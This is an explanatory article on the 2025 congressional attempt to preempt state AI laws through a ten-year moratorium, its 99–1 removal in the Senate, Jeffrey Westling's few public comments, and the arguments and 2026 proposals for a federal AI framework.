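# Jeffrey Westling on federal preemption and the 2025 proposed moratorium on state AI laws

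## What was the 2025 moratorium, and why did the Senate remove it?

In 2025, Republicans in the U.S. Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their laws on artificial intelligence for up to ten years. The House of Representatives passed this moratorium in May as one clause of a large tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Senate Republicans rewrote the clause several times in June, and on July 1 the Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1. The vote did not settle whether Congress should override state AI laws or what should replace them.

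Supporters of the moratorium wanted to prevent what they call a patchwork of differing state AI laws that a company operating nationally must obey at once. Legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, the large majority of them in the states, according to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. At a Senate hearing in May, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said he could hardly imagine how his company would comply with "50 different sets of regulation" (Brown and O'Brien 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

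Jeffrey Westling was director of technology and innovation policy at the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, while Congress fought over the moratorium. He holds a law degree from the University of Colorado and earlier worked as a law clerk at the Federal Communications Commission and a fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The American Action Forum's *Jeffrey Westling* page lists his research fields as telecommunications, online content policy and antitrust, and mentions his panel appearances on deepfakes (fabricated recordings or images of real people). In November 2025 the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) announced his appointment as a senior scholar of innovation policy and described his work as chiefly about broadband deployment and radio spectrum management (ICLE, 2025). He therefore came to the AI debate from telecommunications, and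 the Senate tied its version of the moratorium to a broadband program.

### Preemption by way of the budget

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal statute prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also state in a statute that it displaces state law, which is called express preemption. The moratorium was a form of express preemption, but an unusual one because it included no federal AI rules to replace the state ones.

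Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and Republicans held only 53 seats. The budget reconciliation procedure lets budget legislation pass by simple majority, but the Byrd rule bars provisions that have no effect on the budget, or whose budget effect is incidental to some other purpose. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions break the rule. A ban on enforcing state AI laws is not obviously a budget measure, so its Senate drafters had to recast it as a condition on federal money. That change caused most of the later confusion about whom the ban bound.

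### The House version

The first version of the moratorium was section 43201(c) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1*. For ten years after enactment, it would have barred states and their subdivisions, including cities and counties, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". Automated decision systems included any process derived from statistical modeling or data analytics that issues a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making", so an insurer's conventional pricing formula could have qualified.

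The moratorium would have banned only the enforcement of state AI laws. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, became its most persistent critic there. She pointed out in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that states could still have passed AI laws but would have had little reason to.

One of the two exemptions covered state laws that promote AI. It applied if a law's primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to streamline procedures such as permitting, if the law placed no substantive requirement on AI systems, and if any fee was reasonable and based on cost. A substantive requirement was allowed if it came from federal law, or from a generally applicable law (one that covers conduct whether or not AI is involved) that treated AI and comparable systems alike. The drafters joined the exemption's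 conditions with "and", so read literally, a law had to meet all of them. An ordinary fraud statute would not qualify, because its primary purpose is not to promote AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who supported the moratorium, read the exemption more broadly and said states could still apply consumer-protection laws that do not target AI specifically.

The other exemption covered any provision that carried a criminal penalty. House Republicans added it late, after talks with consumer-protection groups. A committee spokesperson told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the change was meant to protect enforcement against child sexual abuse material. The exemption did not cover civil remedies, so on Cantwell's reading, a state could still have prosecuted someone for spreading a sexual deepfake, but the victim could not have sued under a state AI law.

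The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22, 2025. Its effects on taxes and spending drew far more attention than the AI clause.

### The broadband condition

In the House bill, the moratorium had a thin connection to the budget: it sat beside $500 million for modernizing the Commerce Department's own computer systems, money that no state would receive. On June 5 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, released a new draft that put the moratorium inside the statute for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program. Congress created BEAD, a federal fund of about $42 billion, in 2021 to extend high-speed internet. A committee aide said the Byrd rule had prompted the change, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025).

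The full draft appears in TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025). The draft added $500 million to BEAD and allowed the program to pay for AI infrastructure as well as broadband. A new subsection (p) barred the government from legally committing BEAD money to any state that did not comply with subsection (q), which contained the moratorium. The moratorium again lasted ten years, and its wording was almost the same as in the House version, but the exemptions changed. A generally applicable law no longer had to treat AI and comparable systems the same way to be exempt, and the drafters named the common law as an example of such a law. They also removed the exemption for criminal penalties.

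The committee's Republicans presented the moratorium as a condition on funding, which a state could escape by declining the money. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, disputed that in *The Senate’s AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients*. It cited subsection (q), under which "no eligible entity or political subdivision thereof may enforce" an AI law. "Eligible entity" is the BEAD statute's term for a state, whether or not it has applied for anything, and the sentence doesn't mention funding. Subsection (p) penalized states that broke the moratorium but did not determine which states were subject to it. The June 5 text strongly supports this reading, which was also awkward for Cruz because the Byrd rule keeps free-standing bans on state laws out of reconciliation bills.

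The parliamentarian nonetheless found on June 21 that the provision complied, as CFO Dive reported. Four days later Cruz published a revision that renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", though it would still last ten years. More importantly, the revision rewrote subsection (q) so that the pause would bind only a state or locality "to which amounts made available under this section are obligated" after enactment. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* called the result an "optional $500 million state AI program" and said it would not affect a participating state's "tech-neutral laws", such as those on consumer protection and intellectual property. The $500 million had already been in the June 5 draft.

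This mostly settled the first dispute, because a state that received no BEAD money after enactment was no longer bound. A second dispute followed over which money counted. Cruz said that only the new $500 million did. Cantwell argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that "this section" meant the whole BEAD statute and therefore all $42.45 billion. The government had already obligated that sum to the states, but the revised subsection (p) also covered money obligated for the spending of "any other subgrantee", meaning the internet providers and contractors who would build the networks. No state had yet committed funds to them. Cantwell gave the example of Utah, which had a $317 million allocation and a law requiring businesses to disclose when a customer is dealing with generative AI. By her account, Utah could not have passed its broadband money on to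 any contractor until it certified that it had stopped enforcing that law, even if it never requested any of the new $500 million.

A statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs BEAD, gave her argument some support. He wrote on social media that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws", which an optional program could do only if every state opted in. In *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), the Center for American Progress pointed out that his description differed from Cruz's. Two legal researchers at the Institute for Law & AI also thought a court would most likely apply the condition to the full $42.45 billion. Arnold and Bullock (2025) raised a further difficulty in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*. Courts have read similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act as allowing private companies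 to sue, so a state that took the money would have risked losing it, and an AI developer could probably also have sued to block the state's enforcement.

The parliamentarian apparently had second thoughts too. On June 26 Bloomberg reported that she had advised Cruz to rewrite the text, and a new draft followed the next day. The Center for American Progress accepted that this draft dealt with nearly all of its objections about existing funds, but Arnold and Bullock believed that both of the problems they had raised remained. Cruz's office acknowledged that a state that took the new money could put its older BEAD funds at risk, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). By the end of June the moratorium was probably optional as written, but how freely states could have declined it in practice depended on Lutnick's department,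 which still had to approve each state's final spending plan.

### Blackburn and the five-year compromise

Cruz's more pressing problem was opposition within his own party. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri planned an amendment to strip the provision out. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked the leaders of both chambers to drop it, and 40 state attorneys general also opposed it. They were concerned more about state authority than about any one law. They argued that states were already protecting residents from AI-related harms, and that Congress proposed to stop them while offering no protection of its own. Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, counts four Republican senators who objected openly from the start. Together with the 47 members of the Democratic caucus, they had enough votes to strike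 the provision.

One of the four was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Her state had enacted the ELVIS Act in 2024, with strong backing from Nashville's music industry. The act gives people the right to control commercial use of their voice, including simulations of it, as part of their right to control commercial use of their identity. It also creates liability for unauthorized AI copies. Cruz insisted that his text "does not impact in any way" the Tennessee law, as Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025) reported. Blackburn was not persuaded, and she also worried about the moratorium's effect on state laws on children's online safety. But she had privately circulated to Cruz a proposal, obtained by Axios (2025), for a two-year pause that would have exempted all existing state AI laws.

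On June 29 the two senators compromised on a five-year pause that would still bind only states that took the money. The list of exempt generally applicable laws now included those on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive practices, and the protection of a person's "name, image, voice, or likeness". To be exempt, such laws had to deal with AI systems "without undue or disproportionate burden".

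That phrase undid the agreement. Arnold and Bullock's *The AI Moratorium* (2025), published the same evening, concluded that the compromise would probably fail to protect the very laws it named. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI-generated imitations, so its burden falls almost entirely on AI companies, and a court could easily call that disproportionate. The паper also noted that a comma before the qualification suggested that it applied to the whole list, not only the last item. Cantwell objected more broadly. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* warned that social media companies would invoke the phrase against pending lawsuits over harm to children, and that decades-old state laws on automated telemarketing calls would fall because they treat machines differently from human callers. Some of this was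 advocacy, and a court might have read the clause more narrowly, but Blackburn had bargained to protect the ELVIS Act and had reason to doubt that she had succeeded.

Blackburn withdrew from the deal on the evening of June 30, about a day after it was reached. She said in a statement carried by Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She and Cantwell then offered an amendment to delete the whole section. It came up after four in the morning on July 1, during a 27-hour session of amendment votes. Cruz withdrew the compromise, blamed "outside interests" for its failure, and voted with Blackburn. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the larger bill, cast the only vote to keep the provision. The Senate passed that bill 51 to 50 later that day, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie,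 and President Trump signed it on July 4 without the moratorium.

### Reading the 99–1 vote

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Tillis voting to keep it. The moratorium would have barred enforcement of state AI laws but included no federal rules. Its opponents ranged from Republican governors to Democratic senators. The vote looks like a rejection of preemption, and opponents of preemption have some reason to cite it.

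The 99 votes are almost useless as a measure of senators' opinions on preemption itself, since they include the vote of Cruz, who wrote the provision. Once the compromise had collapsed, the section was going to lose, and its supporters gained nothing by voting for it at four in the morning. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and welcomed the result, said that only hours earlier the moratorium had looked as though it might survive. Cruz said that the compromise would have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support. Nobody can test that claim, but it is plausible given that there were only four Republican objectors. The Center for American Progress (2025) similarly concluded in November that the proposal failed because of how Cruz had to draft it for reconciliation, not because nearly every senator opposes a ban on state AI laws. The Center's judgment carries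 more weight because it had fought the moratorium and would have gained from the opposite reading.

Blackburn objected to suspending state protections before Congress had passed federal ones. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025) describes her as an early supporter who reversed course, but she had already said in May, at a hearing on deepfakes, that there could be no moratorium "until we pass something that is federally preemptive". After the vote, in her office's statement *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), she named the Kids Online Safety Act and a federal privacy law as what Congress should pass before it blocks the states. Cantwell similarly said that removing the provision gave the Senate time to write a national AI framework.

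Supporters of preemption kept pushing for it. Cruz promised to bring the proposal back in another form. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in remarks quoted by Inside Privacy that "hopefully we're gonna have to have state preemption in the end".

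## Should Congress preempt state AI laws? Westling's case and the objections

Westling appears to have said very little in public about whether Congress should preempt state AI laws. There is no known article, op-ed or testimony by him on the moratorium or its removal, so his view of either, and whether it changed, is unknown. His only traceable comment is about a later attempt to pressure the states, and it addresses what Republicans in Congress would tolerate. People who worked close to him argued for preemption, and the merits of the question depend on their arguments and those of their critics.

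### Westling on the draft executive order

A draft executive order titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy" leaked in November 2025. According to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, it would have set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. It would also have directed the Commerce Department to withhold broadband money from states whose laws conflicted with the administration's AI Action Plan, released in July.

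*Jeffrey Westling Quoted in Communications Daily on BEAD Funding Restrictions*, published by Westling's new employer, the International Center for Law and Economics, reproduces his answer to the trade publication about the broadband condition. He expected congressional Republicans to find the condition easier to accept because it applied only to "non-deployment" money, the part of BEAD that states would not need for building networks. Some Republicans already wanted to take that money back. He said they had also complained for two years that BEAD had deployed nothing, and that an order that "shouldn't delay any actual deployment" was "a lot less of a problem" for members who wanted broadband built for their constituents.

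This answers one of the complaints from June, when Cantwell warned that the moratorium would freeze money for construction. But officials projected that the leftover money would total roughly $21 billion, about half of the whole program, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Should BEAD Non-Deployment Funds Be Linked to AI?* (2025). The head of the agency that runs BEAD had just said she assumed states would get to use it. Westling's prediction also left out the other Republican objection. Reason describes Republican lawmakers attacking the draft as a violation of federalism, and a narrower funding condition does not address that objection. Trump still signed an order on December 11.

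Westling does not say in the comment what harm he sees in state AI laws, which laws he has in mind, why Congress should be the one to act, or what he would leave to the states.

### The case his colleagues made

Angela Luna, a technology-policy analyst at the American Action Forum, makes most of the same points in the forum's *The AI Action Plan* (2025), published after the Senate vote. She begins with the number of state AI bills, around 700 in 2024 with more expected in 2025. She argues that almost every small business now uses AI for something, so conflicting laws would raise costs and create legal uncertainty well beyond the technology industry. In her view, only Congress can set durable national rules, because an administration's plan has no force without legislation. Luna concludes that Congress should pass a light-touch federal framework with safeguards against specific harms. She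 also sets out the opposing arguments at some length and does not endorse a moratorium on its own.

Kristian Stout, who directs innovation policy at the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), went further in June 2025, five months before the center announced Westling's appointment. In *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium to BEAD* (2025), he said that "ill-conceived state AI laws" deserved a pause. But he warned that tying the pause to broadband money that states had already been counting on would set a bad precedent, although he allowed that it might be the least harmful option under the Senate's procedures. James Czerniawski, writing in the Washington Examiner's *An important new AI battle is just beginning* (2025) three days after the vote, called the moratorium's removal a mistake that would hurt consumers and businesses.

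Westling may agree with some or all of this, but neither Luna nor Stout was writing on his behalf. Stout distinguished between a good policy and a bad vehicle, which shows how much two supporters of preemption could disagree about the 2025 text.

### Counting the patchwork

People who warn of a patchwork of state laws usually start by citing the thousand or so AI bills of early 2025. On May 9, Frazier and Thierer (2025) put the pace at almost eight a day in *1,000 AI Bills*. Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, is one of the most prolific advocates of preemption. The pace soon dropped. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, was following 1,064 bills while the Senate was still fighting over the moratorium, according to its *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?*, and its total for the whole year was 1,136. Most state legislatures do most of their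 work in the first half of the year, so a daily rate calculated in early May reflects a period when they are near their busiest.

Of the 1,136 AI bills introduced in 2025, states enacted 136, and only 26 of those, or about 2 percent of the bills introduced, directly regulated AI companies. Hayden (2026) cites these figures in *Patchwork or Consensus?* and adds his own count for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. Of 276 AI-related state laws enacted from 2023 through 2025, he found that only 33, or 12 percent, placed specific duties on developers (the companies that build AI systems) or deployers (those that put the systems to use). Those 33 laws came from 12 states.

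Of the other laws, 43 are budget measures, some of which fund university research, job training or the use of AI to forecast wildfires. A Kansas appropriation for consultants, for example, requires little of a company that sells software nationally. Another 82 laws deal with deepfakes. Many of the rest govern how state agencies use AI, or confirm that an existing prohibition still applies when someone uses AI to break it.

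Supporters of preemption have used the bill count in different ways. Frazier and Thierer forecast what would follow "if" the patchwork of state laws took hold, and a thousand bills are reasonable evidence for that forecast. Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, claimed that the wave of bills "has created a fragmented regulatory landscape", but bills don't regulate anything until they are enacted. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a similar leap in 2026 when he cited 1,200 pending bills and described fifty states going in fifty directions.

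Hayden's figure also depends on his judgment of which laws are "specific" to developers or deployers, and he wrote the memo to rebut the administration. The number of such laws may also be growing quickly. If MultiState's 26 laws and Hayden's 33 rest on similar definitions, which is uncertain, most of the laws that regulate AI companies date from 2025. Even a small number of laws can impose a large burden, because California, New York and Texas all appear in Hayden's survey and few national companies can do without those markets.

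Whether the laws conflict matters more than how many there are, and Hayden's descriptions suggest that they mostly add to each other. California requires chatbots to tell users that they are not human at the start of a conversation and at intervals afterward. Maine requires disclosure where a reasonable consumer might otherwise be misled. A company that follows the California rule everywhere will probably satisfy Maine as well. Hiring laws are similar. Brookings' *States are legislating AI but a moratorium could stall their progress* explains that New York City requires audits of AI screening tools and notice to applicants. Illinois forbids employers to use zip codes as a stand-in for race. An employer can comply with all of these rules at once. Doing so will cost more than following one rule, but no state requires what another prohibits.

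But if companies handle differing laws by following the strictest one everywhere, the strictest state ends up making policy for the whole country. Thierer regards that as the real danger, and the House hearing at which he testified in September 2025 had the word "Californication" in its title. His objection would apply even if only one state had passed a law.

A different count shows that the moratorium was much broader than the problem it was meant to solve. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute that opposed the provision, estimated that it could have stopped enforcement of more than 149 laws enacted since 2019 in over 40 states. This count and Hayden's cover different periods and use different definitions, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Both can still be roughly right, because the moratorium defined an automated decision system broadly enough to reach laws that require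 almost nothing of AI developers.

### What compliance costs

The economic argument for preemption depends on fixed costs. A lawyer charges about the same to read a statute for a startup as for Google, so each additional statute takes a larger share of the startup's revenue than of Google's. The International Center for Law and Economics' *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork* makes this argument about state AI laws, and Richards makes it for small businesses generally. The *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an opponent of preemption, catalogs the enacted laws that the moratorium could have voided, but grants that preemption could spare smaller firms compliance costs.

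The size of the effect is much harder to establish. Luna cites a study in which compliance could account for 17 percent of the total cost of building an AI system. But she defines compliance as everything a company does to keep its systems in line with laws, regulations and ethical standards, so the figure does not isolate the extra cost of laws that differ from state to state. A single federal statute would also cost money to follow, and a strict one could cost more than several lenient state laws. The 17 percent figure is therefore an argument for light regulation by either Congress or the states.

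Thierer writes in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* that a simple change to a privacy policy may cost a startup upwards of $6,000 in legal fees. If each of the 12 states in Hayden's count required a separate change at that price, the total would be $72,000, which could hurt a company with five employees but would be negligible for OpenAI. This calculation is generous to Thierer's side because one revision can often cover several states, but it also leaves out audits and impact assessments, which cost more than a new paragraph in a privacy policy.

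Privacy law is the closest test case, because states have passed their own comprehensive privacy statutes without a federal one. The IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers* quotes Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, who called that patchwork "not ideal" but "manageable". He said this was because the state statutes share common concepts. He doubted that AI law would converge in the same way, and thought a patchwork of rules for frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, would be "really damaging".

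That is an informed opinion from someone whose employer would benefit from preemption, and the first half is more persuasive because it goes against his employer's interest. The second half is hard to square with the small-business argument. The frontier laws that Hayden describes apply to developers of large models, who must publish safety protocols and, in New York, report serious incidents within 72 hours. A few very rich companies would bear those costs directly. The startup argument is stronger against laws such as Colorado's, which apply to ordinary businesses that use AI to make decisions about people.

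Varied state laws plausibly burden small firms, and people on both sides accept that they do. But none of these figures shows that the burden is large enough to justify suspending the laws, and nobody in the 2025 debate weighed it against the harms the laws prevent.

### States as testing grounds

Opponents of preemption often call states "laboratories of democracy". One state can try a rule while others watch, so a mistake doesn't bind the whole country. Conservatives made this argument as readily as liberals did. In a June 2025 Fox News op-ed, Daniel Cochrane argued that legislators in Tennessee and Utah were already finding workable solutions and that the moratorium would stop them. Brookings adds that legislators learn something about what is feasible even from vetoed and failed bills, but concedes that the result may be "a patchwork of uneven mandates".

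Both sides cite Colorado. Its 2024 AI Act required developers and deployers to guard against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful bias in automated decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. Deployers had to document impact assessments, and developers had to report publicly on risks. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, worried about the burden and asked Congress to preempt laws like his own state's. Thierer quoted this request with approval in his testimony to the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads* (2025). The legislature tried and failed to rework the act in a special session, and postponed enforcement to June 30, 2026. The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, opposed the moratorium. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, he wrote separately from his counterparts in other states so that he could draw on Colorado's experience.

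Thierer takes the episode as proof that state AI laws are costly and confused, but it is at least as good an example of a state noticing a problem before the law took effect and stopping to fix it. In Virginia, Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed a similar bill on high-risk AI systems in March 2025 because he thought it too rigid and too hard on small companies. ICLE praised the veto as sound economics. Supporters of preemption who welcome that veto have to explain why states cannot make more decisions like it.

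Later events favor the laboratories argument somewhat. In *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press in June that state lawmakers had retreated from the sweeping bills that governors had blocked and were returning with narrower ones. These covered children's use of chatbots, employers' use of AI, and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. Lawmakers seem to be learning from the earlier bills, although the result is also more state laws.

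The argument for state experimentation is weakest when one state's law affects people in other states. Illinois's ban on AI making independent therapeutic decisions covers only therapy in Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, as Hayden describes it, prohibits a frontier developer from releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. A developer that delays a release to comply with New York law will most likely delay it in Ohio too, where voters had no say in the law. Supporters of the New York law can reply that a catastrophe would also affect other states. Both points suggest that Congress is the better body to regulate frontier models, provided that it does regulate them.

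### Preemption with nothing in its place

The most damaging objection to the moratorium was that nothing would have replaced the state laws. The Institute for Law & AI later wrote that the provision would have nearly eliminated targeted state AI regulation and "replaced it with nothing". New America's *‘Big Beautiful’ Reconciliation Bill Will Upend States’ Bottom-Up AI Governance* made the same complaint while the House bill was pending. The 40 state attorneys general called a moratorium without congressional action "irresponsible" in a letter quoted by McDermott's *House Budget Reconciliation Bill Would Delay State AI Regulation*. Luna acknowledges the concern and attributes it to the slow pace of federal legislation.

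Thierer replied in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* that states could still pass and enforce technology-neutral rules under a moratorium, so laws against fraud and discrimination would still apply. This is a good answer for many harms, provided that the moratorium's text protects such laws, which was in doubt for most of the 2025 drafts.

Thierer's reliance on general law fails in two situations. First, some state AI laws create duties that have no equivalent in general law. No fraud statute requires a company to publish its safety protocols, or a chatbot operator to have a plan for users who talk about suicide. General law mostly provides a remedy after someone has been hurt, while these laws are meant to prevent the injury. Second, Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that AI companies have argued in court that general law does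 not cover their products. If they win those cases, the protection that Thierer relies on will shrink. Legislators could pass a new statute to restore it, but the moratorium might block a statute written to cover AI products.

Supporters also said the moratorium would give Congress more time. Richards wrote that ten years would let it develop a unified framework. Andrew Fung of the Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, thought ten years was too long and reconciliation was the wrong procedure. In *The Case for a Targeted AI Moratorium*, Fung (2025) preferred a three-year pause passed as ordinary legislation. A shorter pause limits the damage if Congress does nothing, and it gives companies that dislike state laws much more reason to support a federal law before the pause expires than a ten-year pause would.

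Congress's record since then supports the attorneys general. In June 2026 Levy described federal AI legislation as stalled. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that a draft bill that month paired federal rules with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development. But Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that in December a Utah legislator, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate were still arguing over whether Congress should preempt the states at all. If the House version had become law in July 2025, the moratorium's first seventeen months would have passed without the federal framework it was supposed to make room for. Blocking state laws seems unlikely to have made Congress move faster, since the companies most eager for a federal law would already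 have had what they wanted.

Thierer told the House that Congress had preempted state rules in aviation, railroads, and food and drug safety. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress has rarely preempted state law without supplying federal rules in its place, and that differences among state laws have seldom been enough reason to preempt them. Supporters do have one real precedent, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which LawAI identifies as an exception. It stopped states from regulating fares and routes after Congress had decided that no government should. But Congress expected competition to keep fares down, and the Federal Aviation Administration continued to regulate safety. The 2025 moratorium covered state safety laws as well as commercial ones, and it left no federal AI regulator in charge of either.

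## How does Westling think a federal framework should be designed?

No known text by Westling explains how Congress should design a federal framework for AI. A statute that preempts state AI laws has to settle at least five matters: whether it displaces rules on building AI models, using them, or both; which state laws are exempt; how long preemption lasts; what federal rules apply instead, and whether states may set stricter ones; and who enforces the federal rules. Westling's position on each is unknown, as is his opinion of the two 2026 proposals that addressed most of them, a White House legislative framework in March and a bipartisan House draft in June.

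Westling's main field, telecommunications, offers little evidence of which design he would favor, because its federal statutes could support either a broad or a narrow model of preemption. Since 1993, federal law has barred states from regulating mobile phone companies' rates or keeping them out of the market, but states can still regulate the "other terms and conditions" of service. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 bars states and cities from preventing companies from offering telecommunications service, but lets them manage their own streets and other rights-of-way.

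### Why an executive order is not enough

The White House asked Congress for a law after trying to restrain the states by executive order. In December 2025, Congress left a preemption provision out of the annual defense bill, and Trump then signed the order described in WilmerHale's *White House Issues “One Rule” Executive Order to Curb State AI Regulation* (2025). Besides the Justice Department lawsuits planned in the leaked draft, the order directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, to consider whether their existing powers could override state AI laws.

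An executive order of this kind cannot preempt state law by itself, because the Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, not to a president's instructions to agencies. Mondaq's *The Federal AI Preemption Push* explains that a state law would be overridden only if a court challenge succeeded, an agency acted within powers that Congress had given it, or Congress passed a new statute.

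State AI laws can be challenged in court under the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that stops states from discriminating against interstate commerce even where Congress has not legislated. The Institute for Law & AI predicted that the best-known state laws on frontier safety would probably survive such a challenge, which works best against laws that favor in-state companies. Agency action has a different weakness. The law firm Covington connects the FCC's part of the order to laws such as California's on frontier models, but the FCC regulates communication by wire and radio, and Congress has never expressly given it authority over AI developers.

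The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which has contested every federal preemption effort since the order, goes further. It argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about presidents, but agencies can issue rules that displace state law when Congress has authorized them to.

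### How Congress has preempted technology law before

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 illustrates the pattern that the Carnegie Endowment found, in which Congress supplies federal rules when it overrides state ones. The act displaced state laws that specifically regulated commercial email, including a California statute that would have banned most unsolicited advertising. In their place, Congress prohibited misleading subject lines and required senders to let people opt out. States could still punish deceptive messages and apply laws not specific to email, such as trespass, contract and tort law. The FTC enforces the act, and state attorneys general can also sue under it.

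CAN-SPAM therefore settled all five matters permanently. But insisting on a federal replacement doesn't guarantee a good one. Critics could fairly complain that CAN-SPAM was weaker than the California law it displaced, which would have required consent before the first message.

Congress has sometimes overridden the states without imposing new duties. Section 230 of the Communications Act, passed in 1996, protects online services from most liability for what their users post. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred new state taxes on internet access. In both cases, as with air fares in 1978, Congress targeted a particular kind of regulation or tax. The 2025 moratorium covered almost any subject on which a state might regulate AI, which makes these statutes weak precedents for it.

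The tax law's history is also relevant to how long preemption should last. Congress enacted it for three years, renewed it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. A temporary pause on state AI laws could also become permanent, particularly if companies had built their products around it by then.

A federal replacement for state rules also makes preemption less vulnerable to constitutional challenge. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that forbade states to authorize sports betting, because Congress may regulate private parties but may not give orders to state legislatures. The Court accepted the Airline Deregulation Act, which is also worded as a restriction on states, because in effect it gives airlines a right to set their own fares. A court could probably read an AI moratorium the same way, as giving developers a right to operate free of state rules.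 That reading is easier to defend if the statute also imposes requirements on developers.

### The White House framework

The White House published its framework, a set of recommendations to Congress, on March 20, 2026. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) points out that it changed no law. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* gives the framework's terms on preemption.

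Congress would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States could not regulate AI development, on the grounds that it involves interstate commerce and national security. They could regulate the use of AI but could not unduly burden otherwise lawful uses. They would keep generally applicable laws that protect children and consumers or prohibit fraud, their zoning powers, and control over how their own agencies buy and use AI. The association's summary includes no time limit.

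Most of what states could do about the use of AI would therefore depend on the meaning of "undue burden". Just Security objects that the phrase comes from other areas of law and has no established meaning in preemption cases. It is best known from abortion law, where judges applied it for thirty years and often disagreed about the result. Neither state legislatures nor employers could be sure in advance that a notice requirement for AI hiring tools would survive preemption, even though certainty is one of the main things that supporters of a national standard say they want.

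The framework would also stop states from penalizing developers when someone else uses their models to break the law. If a swindler used a chatbot to write fraudulent letters to pensioners, the state could prosecute the swindler under its fraud statute. It probably could not use that statute against the chatbot's developer, even if the developer had ignored warnings. This provision resembles Section 230, and it would limit some generally applicable laws that the framework otherwise preserves.

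Bregman and Mendelsohn, in *Prepping for White House's Proposed AI Framework*, group the recommendations under six themes: children, energy, intellectual property, censorship, workforce education, and a preference for a lighter federal approach over a new AI regulator. Catastrophic risk from frontier models is not among them, so Congress could follow the framework closely and still remove the state laws on that subject without replacing them, which was the main complaint against the moratorium.

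### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

In June 2026 Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bargain in which large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and for three years states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models". In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026), who works at the technology-policy think tank TechFreedom, treats the draft as the latest attempt at preemption, which will require votes from both parties.

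Like the White House framework, the draft would stop states from regulating AI development. Unlike that framework, it sets an expiry date and imposes federal duties on the subject that matters most to the states with frontier laws. It also appears to leave regulation of AI use largely to the states. On these points it is much closer to how Congress has usually preempted technology law.

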